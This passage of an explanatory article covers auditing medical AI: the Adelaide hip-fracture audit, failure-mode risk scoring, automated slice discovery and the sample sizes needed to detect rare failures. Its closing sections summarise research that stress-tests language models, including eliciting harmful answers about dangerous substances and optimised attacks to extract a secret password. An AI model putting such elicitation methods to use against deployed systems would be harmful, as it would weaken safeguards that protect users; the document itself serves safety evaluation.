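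The team followed the procedure that Liu and colleagues published alongside the study. Liu's group adapted it from a method that Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues designed for technology companies to check their own products. The procedure is meant to find the worst mistake a system could make, whereas ordinary testing measures the best it can do.

The audit begins with *scoping*, in which the auditors write down what the system is for and what it should change. The hip model was meant to detect fractures so that patients could be admitted under orthopedic surgeons, with less waiting and fewer unnecessary scans. The auditors also identify outcomes that should never happen, comparable to operating on the wrong leg.

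In the next step, *mapping*, the auditors trace how a film reaches the model and what happens to the patient after the model's answer, and they list what could go wrong at each point. Doctors are essential because they know which errors a later check would catch and which would send someone home with a broken hip.

The auditors then *collect artefacts*, the documents, data and earlier test results they will need. Liu and colleagues give the full training data a low priority, since a network can make almost no errors on its training films and still do badly on new ones. A description of the training data is often more useful, because it shows which kinds of patients were scarce. The auditors usually don't need the model's code either, because a web page where they can submit new films and see the scores provides most of the benefit and lets the manufacturer keep its design secret.

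*Testing* has three parts. Exploratory error analysis is the error auditing described earlier. In subgroup testing, the auditors measure performance in groups defined by the patient, the disease or a pattern among the errors. In adversarial testing, they change the input or seek out difficult cases to see what makes the model fail.

The last step is *reflection*, when the auditors decide what to do. A developer can retrain the model with more examples of the difficult cases, move the operating point or narrow the intended use. A hospital usually can't alter the model, but it can require a person to check certain cases, send them elsewhere or stop using the product. Liu and colleagues also suggest agreeing in advance on a minimum performance level below which the hospital switches the system off, so staff don't have to argue about it during a crisis.

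### Scoring one failure

The list of risks comes from *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), an engineering method for predicting how a process could fail and deciding which failures to deal with first. Each row describes one failure, its cause and its effect. The auditors score each failure for how severe it is, how likely it is to occur and sometimes how hard it is to detect. They then combine the scores, normally by multiplying them, into a *risk priority number*.

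The table shows an example row for the abnormal bones, scored on the hip audit's scales from 1 to 4. The entries and scores are based on the published results but are not the team's own.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | The model misses a fracture in a hip with abnormal bone |
| Possible cause | Few such hips in the training data, and unusual landmarks |
| Effect | Delayed surgery, a longer stay and a higher risk of death |
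| Severity | 4 (catastrophic) |
| Occurrence | 2 (about four a year) |
| Risk priority number | 4 × 2 = 8, out of a possible 16 |
| Action | Label more of these hips to confirm the failure, and have a radiologist check them in the meantime |

The estimate of four misses a year is very rough. Adelaide's emergency department supplied about 1,600 usable pelvic x-rays a year. These showed about 2,900 hips, of which roughly 410 would be fractured. If 1.5% of the fractured hips had abnormal bones, there would be about six such hips a year, and the model would miss four of them if it kept missing two in three. The false alarms would need a separate row, with about a dozen a year and a lower severity.

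By the same arithmetic, if a hospital of this size installed the model and its sensitivity fell to 75%, it would miss about 100 fractures a year, compared with about 23 at the sensitivity measured in Adelaide. The shift in the operating point could do far more harm than the other problems the audit found, although it is the least strange of them.

Liu and colleagues warn that a risk priority number is only for ranking risks within an audit. It does not measure safety, and no particular value is acceptable or unacceptable. The severity and frequency scores are subjective, and multiplying them can produce odd results. A catastrophic failure that occurs once a year scores 4 × 1 = 4, and so does a trivial one that occurs several times a day. A death is hundreds of times worse than a nuisance, but the severity scale stops at 4, so rare catastrophes can rank lower than they should.

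Scoring detection can correct some of this. The hip audit left detection out because the existing workflow would not easily catch most of the risks, so they would all have had similar detection scores. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* includes it in a sample analysis that uses much wider scales. A hardware failure gets a priority of only 5 because it is uncommon and staff would notice it immediately. A wrong prediction from a non-robust model gets 240, the highest priority in the table, mainly because its detection score is the worst possible.

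Liu and colleagues say that if further monitoring confirms the problem with deformed bones, one remedy would be to exclude those hips from the model's intended use. A person or another program would then have to recognise them before the model analyses the X-ray. This may be feasible, since the Adelaide system already excludes hips with metal implants automatically. But Liu and colleagues also worry that excluding certain patients from a system could make it acceptable for them to receive worse care.

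### Can anyone conclude much from six hips?

The audit's most striking findings are based on only six abnormal hips and one displaced fracture. A different sample of 400 films might have contained neither problem, and anyone who looks for a pattern in ten errors will probably find one.

The errors on the abnormal hips are unlikely to be due to chance alone. If the ten errors had fallen at random among the 400 films, the chance of at least three landing on those six hips would be about 1 in 4,600. That figure overstates the evidence, because the radiologist defined the group after seeing the errors. But even if she would have noticed a cluster in any of 100 equally small groups, the chance of finding one this strong would be only about 2%. The error rate on abnormal hips is much less certain than the existence of a problem, because with only six hips, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from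 about 12% to 88%.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues anticipated the objection and replied that an audit looks for possible sources of poor performance and does not try to prove a statistical effect. Drug safety works in a similar way. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* explains that a report of a patient becoming ill after taking a drug is a signal, and someone then has to investigate whether the drug was responsible.

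The reply defends the method well, but it limits what anyone can say about the results. The University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022) described the model's failures as ones that occur "repeatably" and included obviously broken bones among them. But there was only one displaced fracture, which is too few to show a repeatable failure. Liu and colleagues also say that a larger sample should confirm any subgroup finding, and the team could have assembled one. They relabelled only the 400 films in the reader study. At the same frequency, the other 4,177 test films would contain about 60 more hips with abnormal bones, enough to show whether the model really fails on them.

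*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) describes a way to find patients about whom clinical prediction models disagree. It presents its results with similar caution, reporting how likely its tests are to detect a real difference and stating that a positive result shows where to investigate but not that a model is unsafe.

### What other audits have found

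Several later studies have found the same broad kinds of problem, though few have inspected individual errors so closely. The closest match to the displaced fracture is the cancer in the British mammography study that the software failed to locate but only 9% of human readers missed. That was also a single error by a system that performed very well on average.

Weak subgroups are a much more common finding. *Multivariate Analysis on Performance Gaps of Artificial Intelligence Models in Screening Mammography* (2023) had the opposite problem from the Adelaide tables. Nearly every subgroup differed significantly until the researchers accounted for the overlap between them. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that software can also find such gaps in medical imaging models.

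Some failures develop only after a hospital starts using a system. The Lancet Digital Health describes an investigation by the news site STAT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology into a program from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Over ten years, the program's AUC fell from 0.73 to 0.53, barely better than chance, as the hospital's coding system and patients changed. This was worse than the shift at Stanford because the program had lost its ability to rank patients by risk, which a new operating point could not have fixed.

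The frequency of bizarre errors is hard to estimate because many researchers don't look for them. Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of AI already require an analysis of errors. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a plan for a systematic review, proposes to count how many randomised trials describe such an analysis. Four years after the Adelaide audit, Al Hajaj (2026) wrote that doubts remained about which types of error fracture-detection software commonly makes.

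The gap has practical causes. Few people have both the medical and technical skills an audit needs, and manufacturers often keep their models and data private. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has recommended that every imaging department appoint a radiologist able to audit its AI regularly. But Liu and colleagues point out that hospitals seldom know which patients the model got wrong, because nobody routinely establishes the correct diagnosis for every film. In Adelaide, the radiologist could inspect all ten errors only because the team had already used months of follow-up to find out which hips were broken.

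## Can software find failing subgroups that nobody has labelled?

The radiologist in Adelaide had only ten errors to look through. A model tested on tens of thousands of images can make thousands of errors, too many for one person to examine closely. *Slice discovery* is an automated search for coherent groups of cases, or slices, on which a model performs badly. It can find groups that nobody thought to label, but current methods miss many of them and report groups on which the model does no worse than usual.

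### How the search works

Most methods have four steps. First, a neural network converts each image into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar numbers. A clustering program then groups images whose vectors are close together, often also using the audited model's errors. Next, the program ranks the groups by how much worse the audited model does on them than on other images. Finally, a person or a language model tries to describe what the images in the worst groups share. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out that the search needs images the audited model has not trained on, since its few mistakes on training images reveal little.

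Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried an early version on two of the models described earlier, the one that did badly on collapsed lungs without chest drains and the one that did badly on worn joints. They took the vectors from the audited model itself and grouped them by *k-means*. This method starts with a set number of centres, assigns each image to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps. They ignored clusters of 100 images or fewer, then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few.

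| Known subclass | Share of high-error cluster | Share of low-error cluster | Share of all positive cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest drains, among collapsed lungs | 17% | 84% | 80% |
| Metal implants, among abnormal limbs | 29% | 26% | 11% |
| Worn joints, among abnormal limbs | 12% | 8% | 43% |

Someone comparing the two collapsed-lung clusters would have had a good chance of noticing the drains. Comparing the limb clusters would not have helped anyone notice the worn joints. These were scarce in both clusters, so most of them were apparently in clusters that the procedure did not select.

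One likely reason for the difference is that the collapsed-lung model used drains as a cue, so its vectors had to reflect whether a drain was present. A model's vectors don't have to reflect a feature that it doesn't use.

### Borrowing another network's view of the images

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) took the vectors from an outside network instead. For photographs it used CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures to give an image and a matching description similar vectors. For chest x-rays it used networks trained in a similar way on medical images and text.

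Domino assumes that the images come from several hidden groups. Each group has its own typical appearance, its own mix of true diagnoses and its own mix of model outputs. The program estimates how strongly an image belongs to each group:

**Weight of a group = size × fit of appearance × (share with the same diagnosis × share with the same output)^γ**

The setting γ controls how much the model's errors affect the grouping. Suppose two equally large groups contain only images of collapsed lungs, and the model misses 10% of group A and 80% of group B. It also misses the collapsed lung in a new image, which fits the appearance of group A four times as well as that of group B. If γ is 0, only appearance counts, and the image has an 80% chance of belonging to A. If γ is 1, the weights are 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 for A and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 for B, so the image has a 67% chance of belonging to B. If γ is too high,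 the images in a group share a type of error but don't look alike.

Domino names a group by averaging the group's vectors, subtracting the average for the most common class in the group, and finding the phrase, out of thousands, that best matches the result.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino 1,235 times on photographs, chest x-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each test had a known group on which the model did badly because the group was rare, had wrong labels or lacked a shortcut feature. Domino found 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, the first name it suggested was correct for 35% to 41% of groups, depending on the cause of the failure. Overall, Domino missed almost two thirds of the known groups, and the researchers warned that such tools could give developers "a false sense of security".

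Another measure was *precision-at-10*, the share of the ten most typical images in a discovered group that belong to the known one. On photographs, CLIP's vectors scored nearly 15 points higher than the audited model's own, but the advantage was much smaller when the model relied on a shortcut. For shortcuts, a crude method that sorted the images into correct detections, correct clearances, misses and false alarms did better than Domino's clustering. The radiologist who discovered the chest drain problem did something similar by looking through the model's misses.

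### Fifteen groups of chest x-rays

A real audit, unlike a test with known groups, has no correct answers to check the software's results against. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), by Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, applied a simplified version of Domino to a model that looks for enlarged hearts. The images came from CheXpert Plus, a collection of 223,228 chest x-rays with unusually detailed records. The researchers used part of the collection to define 15 groups, then measured the model's performance on 22,281 other images. They compared these groups with 17 based on recorded information, such as sex, age and the angle of the x-ray.

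| Measure | Range across discovered groups | Range across recorded groups |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of enlarged heart | 8–61% | 10–24% |
| Accuracy | 0.61–0.92 | 0.80–0.94 |
| Sensitivity | 0.10–0.98 | 0.39–0.60 |
| AUC | 0.67–0.89 | 0.82–0.88 |

The difference in accuracy looks impressive, but accuracy depends on how common the disease is:

**Accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity**

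Across the whole test set, the model's sensitivity was 0.47 and its specificity 0.94, so it was much better at recognising normal hearts than at finding enlarged ones. If both figures were the same in every group, accuracy would still be 0.90 in a group where 8% of patients had the disease and 0.65 in one where 61% did. Differences in prevalence alone could therefore explain most of the range in accuracy.

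Bissoto and colleagues acknowledge this and point to sensitivity and AUC, which don't depend directly on prevalence. Sensitivity in seven of the 15 groups differed significantly from sensitivity on the remaining images. AUC differed significantly in only one group, A5.

These gaps may be partly artificial too, because the software used the model's outputs to form the groups. If it had put every flagged image in one group and every cleared image in another, sensitivity would have been 100% in the first and zero in the second, even if the model worked equally well for every kind of patient. A5 is close to the first group, since the model flagged nearly every image in it (sensitivity 0.98, specificity 0.02).

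A5's accuracy of 0.61 is therefore roughly the share of its flagged hearts that really were enlarged. The published figures imply that this share was about 0.58 across the whole test set, so A5, the group with the worst accuracy, may be little more than a sample of the model's positive results. This selection could also partly explain its low AUC, because a group with only high scores leaves out the easy comparisons between high and low scores. The researchers found no recorded patient or image characteristic that explained A5.

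Some other groups are more useful to an investigator. In A0, which had many men with a high body mass index, the model found only about 10% of the enlarged hearts. A10 had many patients with pacemakers, and the model's accuracy on it was 0.76. The AUC for A10 was 0.87, about the same as overall, so the model still ranked these patients well, and a different operating point might help them.

The clearest evidence that the method can work comes from an experiment with artificial marks. The researchers added a hospital tag and bright vertical lines to x-rays, using each mark much more often on images that showed enlarged hearts. Without any information about the marks, the software separated the images into groups with neither mark, one or the other, or both. But the marks were meant to affect the model strongly, and real causes of failure may have weaker effects.

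The groups also depend on the outside network, so an auditor who runs the search once gets one of several possible lists. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images, the performance gaps were similar but the groups were different. Four of the 15 groups were now associated with lung disease, compared with none before.

### Giving the search different information

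To look for failing subgroups, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, used the radiologist's report and the technical data stored with each x-ray as well as the image. They deliberately created three faults in models trained on MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection, and repeated each experiment 100 times. The table gives the average precision-at-10. The last row shows the share of all errors that had the relevant feature, without clustering.

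| Information used | Shortcut: medical devices | Rare cases: side views | Wrong labels: frontal views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and technical data | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Technical data | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Report and technical data | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| No clustering | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The technical data did best on side views because they record the view, so an ordinary table of results by view could have found that fault. When the fault was wrong labels, clustering the images was no better than looking at all the errors together. The scores are also somewhat generous, because the software could return up to five groups and the researchers scored the one that best matched the fault. An auditor who didn't already know the fault could not choose the group that way.

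*Beyond Metadata* deals with hospitals that have images but few records. Its system, CAPRA, estimates properties such as age, view and image quality from the image itself, so its groups come with names. It uses a small set of fully recorded cases to correct the estimates. On photographs of the retina, in 83% of cases its groups agreed with the recorded property most closely linked to failure, compared with 38% for groups based on the image alone. For skin lesions, the figures were 82% and 29%. The model's performance on skin lesions differed by as much as 50 percentage points between parts of the body. On chest x-rays, the image-only groups agreed slightly more often, at 72% against 71%.

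CAPRA can only look for failures along properties that someone has chosen in advance. It would not have identified the chest drain problem unless drains were on the list.

In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) clustered images by how much of their variation comes from broad shapes and how much from fine detail, which depends on things like sharpness and noise. The clustering did not use what the images show. They trained models on CheXpert and tested them on CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, NIH and PadChest, which is from Spain.

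On NIH films, the AUC for detecting fluid around the lungs was 0.835 overall and between 0.82 and 0.87 in every group based on age, sex or view. In the worst group that the new method found, it was 0.645. This matches the figure for a group of outliers that the researchers made by merging all clusters of fewer than ten images. These images may have little in common except that they are unusual. The model did worse on the outliers in seven of nine comparisons on outside datasets and better in the other two. The outlier result could still be useful as a warning to check unusual images, but it gives a developer little idea of what to fix.

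### What the search misses

A clustering program needs enough similar cases to form a cluster. The six Adelaide hips with abnormal bone would have been far too few for the early k-means test, and no program can form a group from one displaced fracture. In the wrong-label experiment by Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, the affected group made up 60 of 300 test images. More than half the runs that used only technical data produced no usable group, and every version improved when the affected group grew to 90 images.

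In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) measured how much such methods miss. They trained models to fail on chosen groups of images, first simple drawings of shapes and then real photographs. The table shows the share of those groups each method found.

| Method | Drawings | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
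| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

The gap is wider than the table suggests, because the researchers defined success more leniently for photographs. They also developed one of the methods, PlaneSpot, themselves. All four methods did worse when a model had several weaknesses, often because they merged two or more into one group. Most also had more trouble with narrowly defined groups, such as elephants with people, which tend to be rare. A medical model is likely to have several weaknesses, and some of the dangerous ones will be rare.

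The software can miss even a large failing group if the vectors don't capture what its members share. Halimi and colleagues argue that a network learns during training to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to the diagnosis, so its vectors may not capture the property that caused the failure. Using vectors from an outside network avoids this problem, but they may miss other properties.

*CB-SLICE* (2026) uses the audited model itself, but the model must be designed to predict named concepts first and then base its answer on them. The software can then trace a group of errors to the concepts the model got wrong. A hospital could not use this method on a product with a different design.

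### Groups that only look bad

The more groups a program examines, the more likely it is that one will look bad by chance. Suppose a model works equally well on 15 groups, and an auditor runs an independent test on each with a 5% risk of a false finding. The chance of at least one false finding is 54%. Bissoto and colleagues guarded against this with a Bonferroni correction, which makes the standard for each test stricter as the number of tests grows. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) warns that the danger is greatest in small samples, where most groups contain few cases.

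Repantis, Gawde and Singh (*Measurement Under Selection*, 2026) studied this problem in a language model that answers questions about documents. Their method, JANUS, starts with a list of properties, such as whether a question is long, and compares the model's error rates on questions with and without each one. It then shuffles the properties among the questions to create decoys, which show how large a difference can arise by chance. A real property has to stand out from the decoys and then show a similar difference on a separate set of questions.

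In one simulation with 41 properties and no real patterns, JANUS still selected at least one property in 23% of runs. The check on separate questions cut this to 8.5%, and using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 cut it to about 4%. A standard statistical correction with the same check produced false findings in only 1.4% of runs, so the decoys had no advantage there. The two stages of checking can also miss real differences. In a simulation the size of the 160-question audit, JANUS confirmed a real 10-point difference in error rates only 3% of the time.

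Clustering on errors can also make a failure look broader than it is. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly identifies 90% of zebras photographed with people. A program looking for errors might return only the other 10%, and its user would conclude that the model always fails on zebras with people. That description fits every image in the group, but it also fits the 90% that the model gets right.

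### Can people tell what a group has in common?

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how often this happens. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs processed by a model that detects everyday objects. Some groups came from Domino or PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the model's errors. The students described where they thought the model did badly, and the researchers then tested the model on a new sample of photographs matching each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on those photographs.

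| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. Even with Domino, about a quarter of the descriptions would have led a developer to fix something that wasn't clearly broken.

Descriptions that seemed to fit well were no more likely to be correct. Those that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all groups from the two methods. The three students who described each group all gave the same description for only 25% of groups, and gave three different ones for 30%. Radiologists looking at x-rays might do better, since they know more about what could matter, but medical differences can also be harder to see.

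Automatic descriptions have similar problems. In the frontal-view experiment by Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, the software's most distinctive word was "portable", which was a good clue only to someone who knew that portable x-ray machines usually take frontal views. Bissoto and colleagues compared their groups with recorded patient and image data and still marked seven of the 15 descriptions as wholly or partly "unknown". They suggest that a hospital could send such cases to a specialist anyway. This would be reasonable if the model reliably did worse on them, but the specialist would not know what to look for.

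It is safest to treat a discovered group as a hypothesis. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) recommends finding all the examples that fit a description, including those the model gets right, before deciding that it fails on them. *GH-ESD* (2025) builds a similar check into the search by testing whether errors become more common as images fit a proposed description more closely. Checking the chest-drain group would mean labelling drains in a new set of x-rays and comparing the error rates with and without drains.

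### Can the groups help repair the model?

Once a developer has a group, she can train the model to do better on it. Ordinary training reduces the average loss across all cases, so a small group has little influence. *Worst-group training*, usually by a method called Group DRO, reduces the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

**Ordinary training: minimise Σ (share of group × average loss in group)**

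**Worst-group training: minimise the largest average loss in any group**

Suppose that, out of 1,000 patients, 950 are ordinary and 50 belong to a difficult group. A model trained in the standard way makes 38 errors on the ordinary patients (4%) and 20 on the difficult group (40%), or 58 in total. A model given worst-group training makes 57 errors on the ordinary patients (6%) and 10 on the difficult group (20%), or 67 in total. The second model makes ten fewer errors on the difficult group but 19 more on the ordinary patients, so it does less harm overall only if an error in the difficult group is more than 1.9 times as harmful as an error on an ordinary patient.

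Bissoto and colleagues used Group DRO to improve their heart model on A10, the group with many pacemakers. They then tested it on 200 images that other researchers had labelled for pacemakers. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. This is a small gain on a small sample and could be due to chance. The test also doesn't show whether the model became less accurate for patients outside this sample. The training needed no pacemaker labels, so the method would save labelling work if the gain holds up.

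The quality of the groups matters a lot. In *Beyond Metadata*, Group DRO with automatically guessed groups had a worst-group accuracy of 52% on retinas, 21% on skin lesions and 48% on chest x-rays. With CAPRA's groups, these rose to 70%, 33% and 61%. But on chest x-rays, a simpler method that retrained only the network's final layer on balanced data reached 78% without CAPRA's groups and 75% with them.

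Plumb and colleagues cite research in which fixing one weakness often made others worse. So a developer who repairs a model for one group has to retest it on all the others, but she can't do that for a group the search never found.

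## How many cases does it take to find or rule out a rare failure?

Suppose one patient in 1,000 belongs to a subclass on which a model fails half the time. The model then makes one extra error per 2,000 patients, which lowers its overall accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. If the model is about 95% accurate, a drop that small would go unnoticed in a test of 6,000 patients, which measures accuracy only to within about half a percentage point. To find the failure, someone has to come across the individual errors.

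### Finding a failure and ruling one out

The chance that a test of *n* unselected cases includes at least one of these errors is:

**Chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p × e)ⁿ**

As before, *p* is the subclass's share of all cases and *e* is the model's error rate within it. If *p* is 0.001 and *e* is 0.5, a test needs about 6,000 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one of these failures. A test the size of Adelaide's, with 4,577 images, would have a 90% chance, and a test of 400 unselected images would have only an 18% chance.

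An auditor who sees one such error may still not recognise a failure mode, because a model that is 95% accurate makes about 300 other errors in 6,000 cases. For a 95% chance of at least three errors from the subclass, enough to suggest a pattern, the test needs about 12,600 cases, and the auditor has to look through about 630 other errors.

Ruling a failure out takes many more cases. If a model's true error rate on a subclass is 1%, it has a 5% chance of getting 299 cases in a row right. So 299 cases without an error are reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1%. A shortcut for this calculation is the *rule of three*, which says that after *n* cases without an error, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. The table gives the exact numbers.

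| Failure rate to rule out | Error-free subclass cases | Unselected cases, if the subclass is 1 in 100 | Unselected cases, if it is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 5,900 | 59,000 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 29,900 | 299,000 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 299,500 | 2,995,000 |

These are best-case numbers. If the model makes a single error on the subclass cases, the number required rises from 299 to 473. A model whose true failure rate is 0.5%, comfortably below the target, would still have a 78% chance of making at least one error in 299 cases. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, so 299 films of 30 patients would provide much less evidence than 299 films of different patients.

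When errors do occur, an exact interval shows which true error rates are compatible with them. The model misread three of the six Adelaide hips with abnormal bone, which gives the range of 12% to 88% reported earlier. If the true rate were below 12%, three or more errors in six would happen less than 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is calculated the same way, from the chance of three or fewer errors. If the model had misread 30 of 60 such hips, the interval would have been 37% to 63%.

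Published averages narrow the possibilities less than one might expect. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, calculated the worst sensitivity that an average could hide:

**Lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / subgroup's share of cases**

Sixty-four published sensitivities for Lunit's chest x-ray product averaged 84%. Women made up 47% of the patients on average, so sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. For a group that made up 14% of the patients, it could be zero. These are mathematical limits, not estimates of the product's real performance, but the averages alone don't rule them out.

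Even a large subgroup needs many test cases. Walston and colleagues estimated that a tuberculosis study needs 139 infected patients of each sex to measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points for each. If 10% of patients have the disease, that means about 2,800 patients in total. They judged that 14 of 21 published tuberculosis datasets might be too small.

### Enriching the test set

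A developer who already suspects a subclass can search hospital records for it and build an *enriched* test set, which contains a far higher share of these cases than ordinary practice does. She then has to label 299 cases instead of 299,000. But the records may not hold enough cases. Only about three of Adelaide's 2,900 hips a year would belong to a subclass of 1 in 1,000, so collecting 299 would take that hospital about a century, or a hundred similar hospitals about a year.

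Searching radiologists' reports can also distort her result, because she finds the cases that a radiologist recognised, and these may be easier for the model too.

An enriched set exaggerates how often the model fails in practice, so its results need reweighting. Each error counts in proportion to how common its subclass is among real patients (*p*) compared with the test set (*q*):

**Estimated error rate = (1/n) × Σ (p / q), added up over the errors**

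Suppose the test has 300 cases from the subclass, with 150 errors, and 700 ordinary cases, with 28 errors. The raw error rate is 17.8%. In practice the subclass makes up 1 in 1,000 cases, so each of its errors has a weight of 0.001/0.3, or 1/300, and each ordinary error has a weight of 0.999/0.7, or about 1.43. The weighted errors add up to about 40.5 in 1,000 cases, an error rate of 4.05%. The developer has to estimate *p*, the subclass's share of cases in practice, from ordinary patients, because the test set is enriched. If the subclass is three times as common as she thinks, its errors will do three times as much harm as she expects.

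Statisticians call this method *importance sampling*, and it also works for language models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered version, and reweighted the results to match the original model. Their estimates agreed with those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

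The method works only if the substitute source can produce everything the real one can. If a subclass is missing from the test set, its *q* is zero, and no weight can correct for that. Enrichment therefore helps only with subclasses that someone has thought of or an automated search has identified. Failures that nobody suspects can be found only in the unselected part of the test set, where finding one may still take thousands of cases.

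### Edited and synthetic images

When real cases are too scarce, a developer can make some by drawing a fracture onto an X-ray of a healthy hip or by having an image generator produce a whole X-ray. Edited images can help show which cues a model relies on, but they are much less useful for measuring a failure rate. For example, 299 X-rays edited from those of ten patients still test the model on only ten patients' anatomy.

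Realism is also hard to judge by eye. Zech and colleagues' network could identify a hospital from small patches of an X-ray, so a model might react to traces of editing that no radiologist can see. A better check is to generate synthetic images of a subclass that has plenty of real cases, and compare the model's error rates on the synthetic and real images. If the rates match, the developer has some reason to trust synthetic images of a rarer subclass, though the generator may be worse at producing images that were rare in its training data. A failure on a synthetic image is still a useful lead that a handful of real cases may confirm, and it is more informative than a pass.

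The same problem arises when researchers generate inputs for language models. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) produced prompts from a fixed mathematical recipe and estimated how often they triggered extremely long or repetitive answers. Their method tests a batch of prompts, keeps the worst ones, generates variations that are at least as bad, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, three rounds reach the worst 1 in 1,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations. However, the estimated probabilities varied considerably with the recipe as well as the model, so the researchers describe them as reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

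### Forecasting from near misses

Some correct answers are closer to being wrong than others. At the Adelaide model's operating point of 0.62, a fracture that scores 0.63 and one that scores 0.99 both count as successes, but the first was nearly a miss. Near misses might therefore help predict errors that a test was too small to include.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed this idea at Anthropic. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so each question has some probability, *P*, of producing a harmful answer. The researchers convert it to a score:

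**ψ = −log(−log P)**

They then look at the ten highest scores in the test and assume that they follow a straight line:

**log(share of questions scoring above ψ) = aψ + b**

Extending the line gives a forecast for questions rarer than any in the test. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 questions has a 1.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has a 3.6% chance. Their scores are −1.5 and −1.2, so each tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.3. The riskiest 1 in 100,000 should then score −0.6, which corresponds to a 16% chance.

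Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against sets of up to 90,000 questions, mostly attempts to get instructions for making dangerous substances. The forecast for the riskiest question was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 questions to predict the riskiest of 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases. To save computation, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence in most of these tests, although a model could give the same information in many other ways.

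The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data and that the test includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) sets out both assumptions and describes an experiment built to violate the second. A model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one, so the forecast was too low.

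Forecasts also failed on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took user messages to chatbots that a dataset had marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They then trained models to have more predictable tails. This reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold in the password experiment but only about threefold on the toxic prompts.

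None of these tests involved medical images, but the second assumption would be a problem there too. A line fitted to faint fractures that the model nearly missed could predict how many fainter ones it will miss. It could not predict that the model will miss an obvious fracture for a different reason, unless the test already contained similar fractures with unusually low scores.

Another approach is to look inside the model. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often small language models would produce a particular word or word fragment in response to random inputs. They chose outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they had measured by running about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 inputs.

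One group of methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that trigger the rare output. The main alternative split the network's final internal state into two parts and assumed that the parts were independent. Pairing every first part with every second part then turned 65,536 real examples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was more accurate and that both beat plain sampling.

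Wu and Hilton produced that ranking after using the known probabilities to adjust each method's estimates, which nobody could do in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without the adjustment. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero. The method that assumed independence overestimated, especially for the rarest outputs. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, but its estimates varied more. When they penalised underestimates heavily, as a safety auditor might, the method that assumed independence did better. All the models were tiny, with at most four layers, so it is unclear how well any of these methods would work on a medical product.

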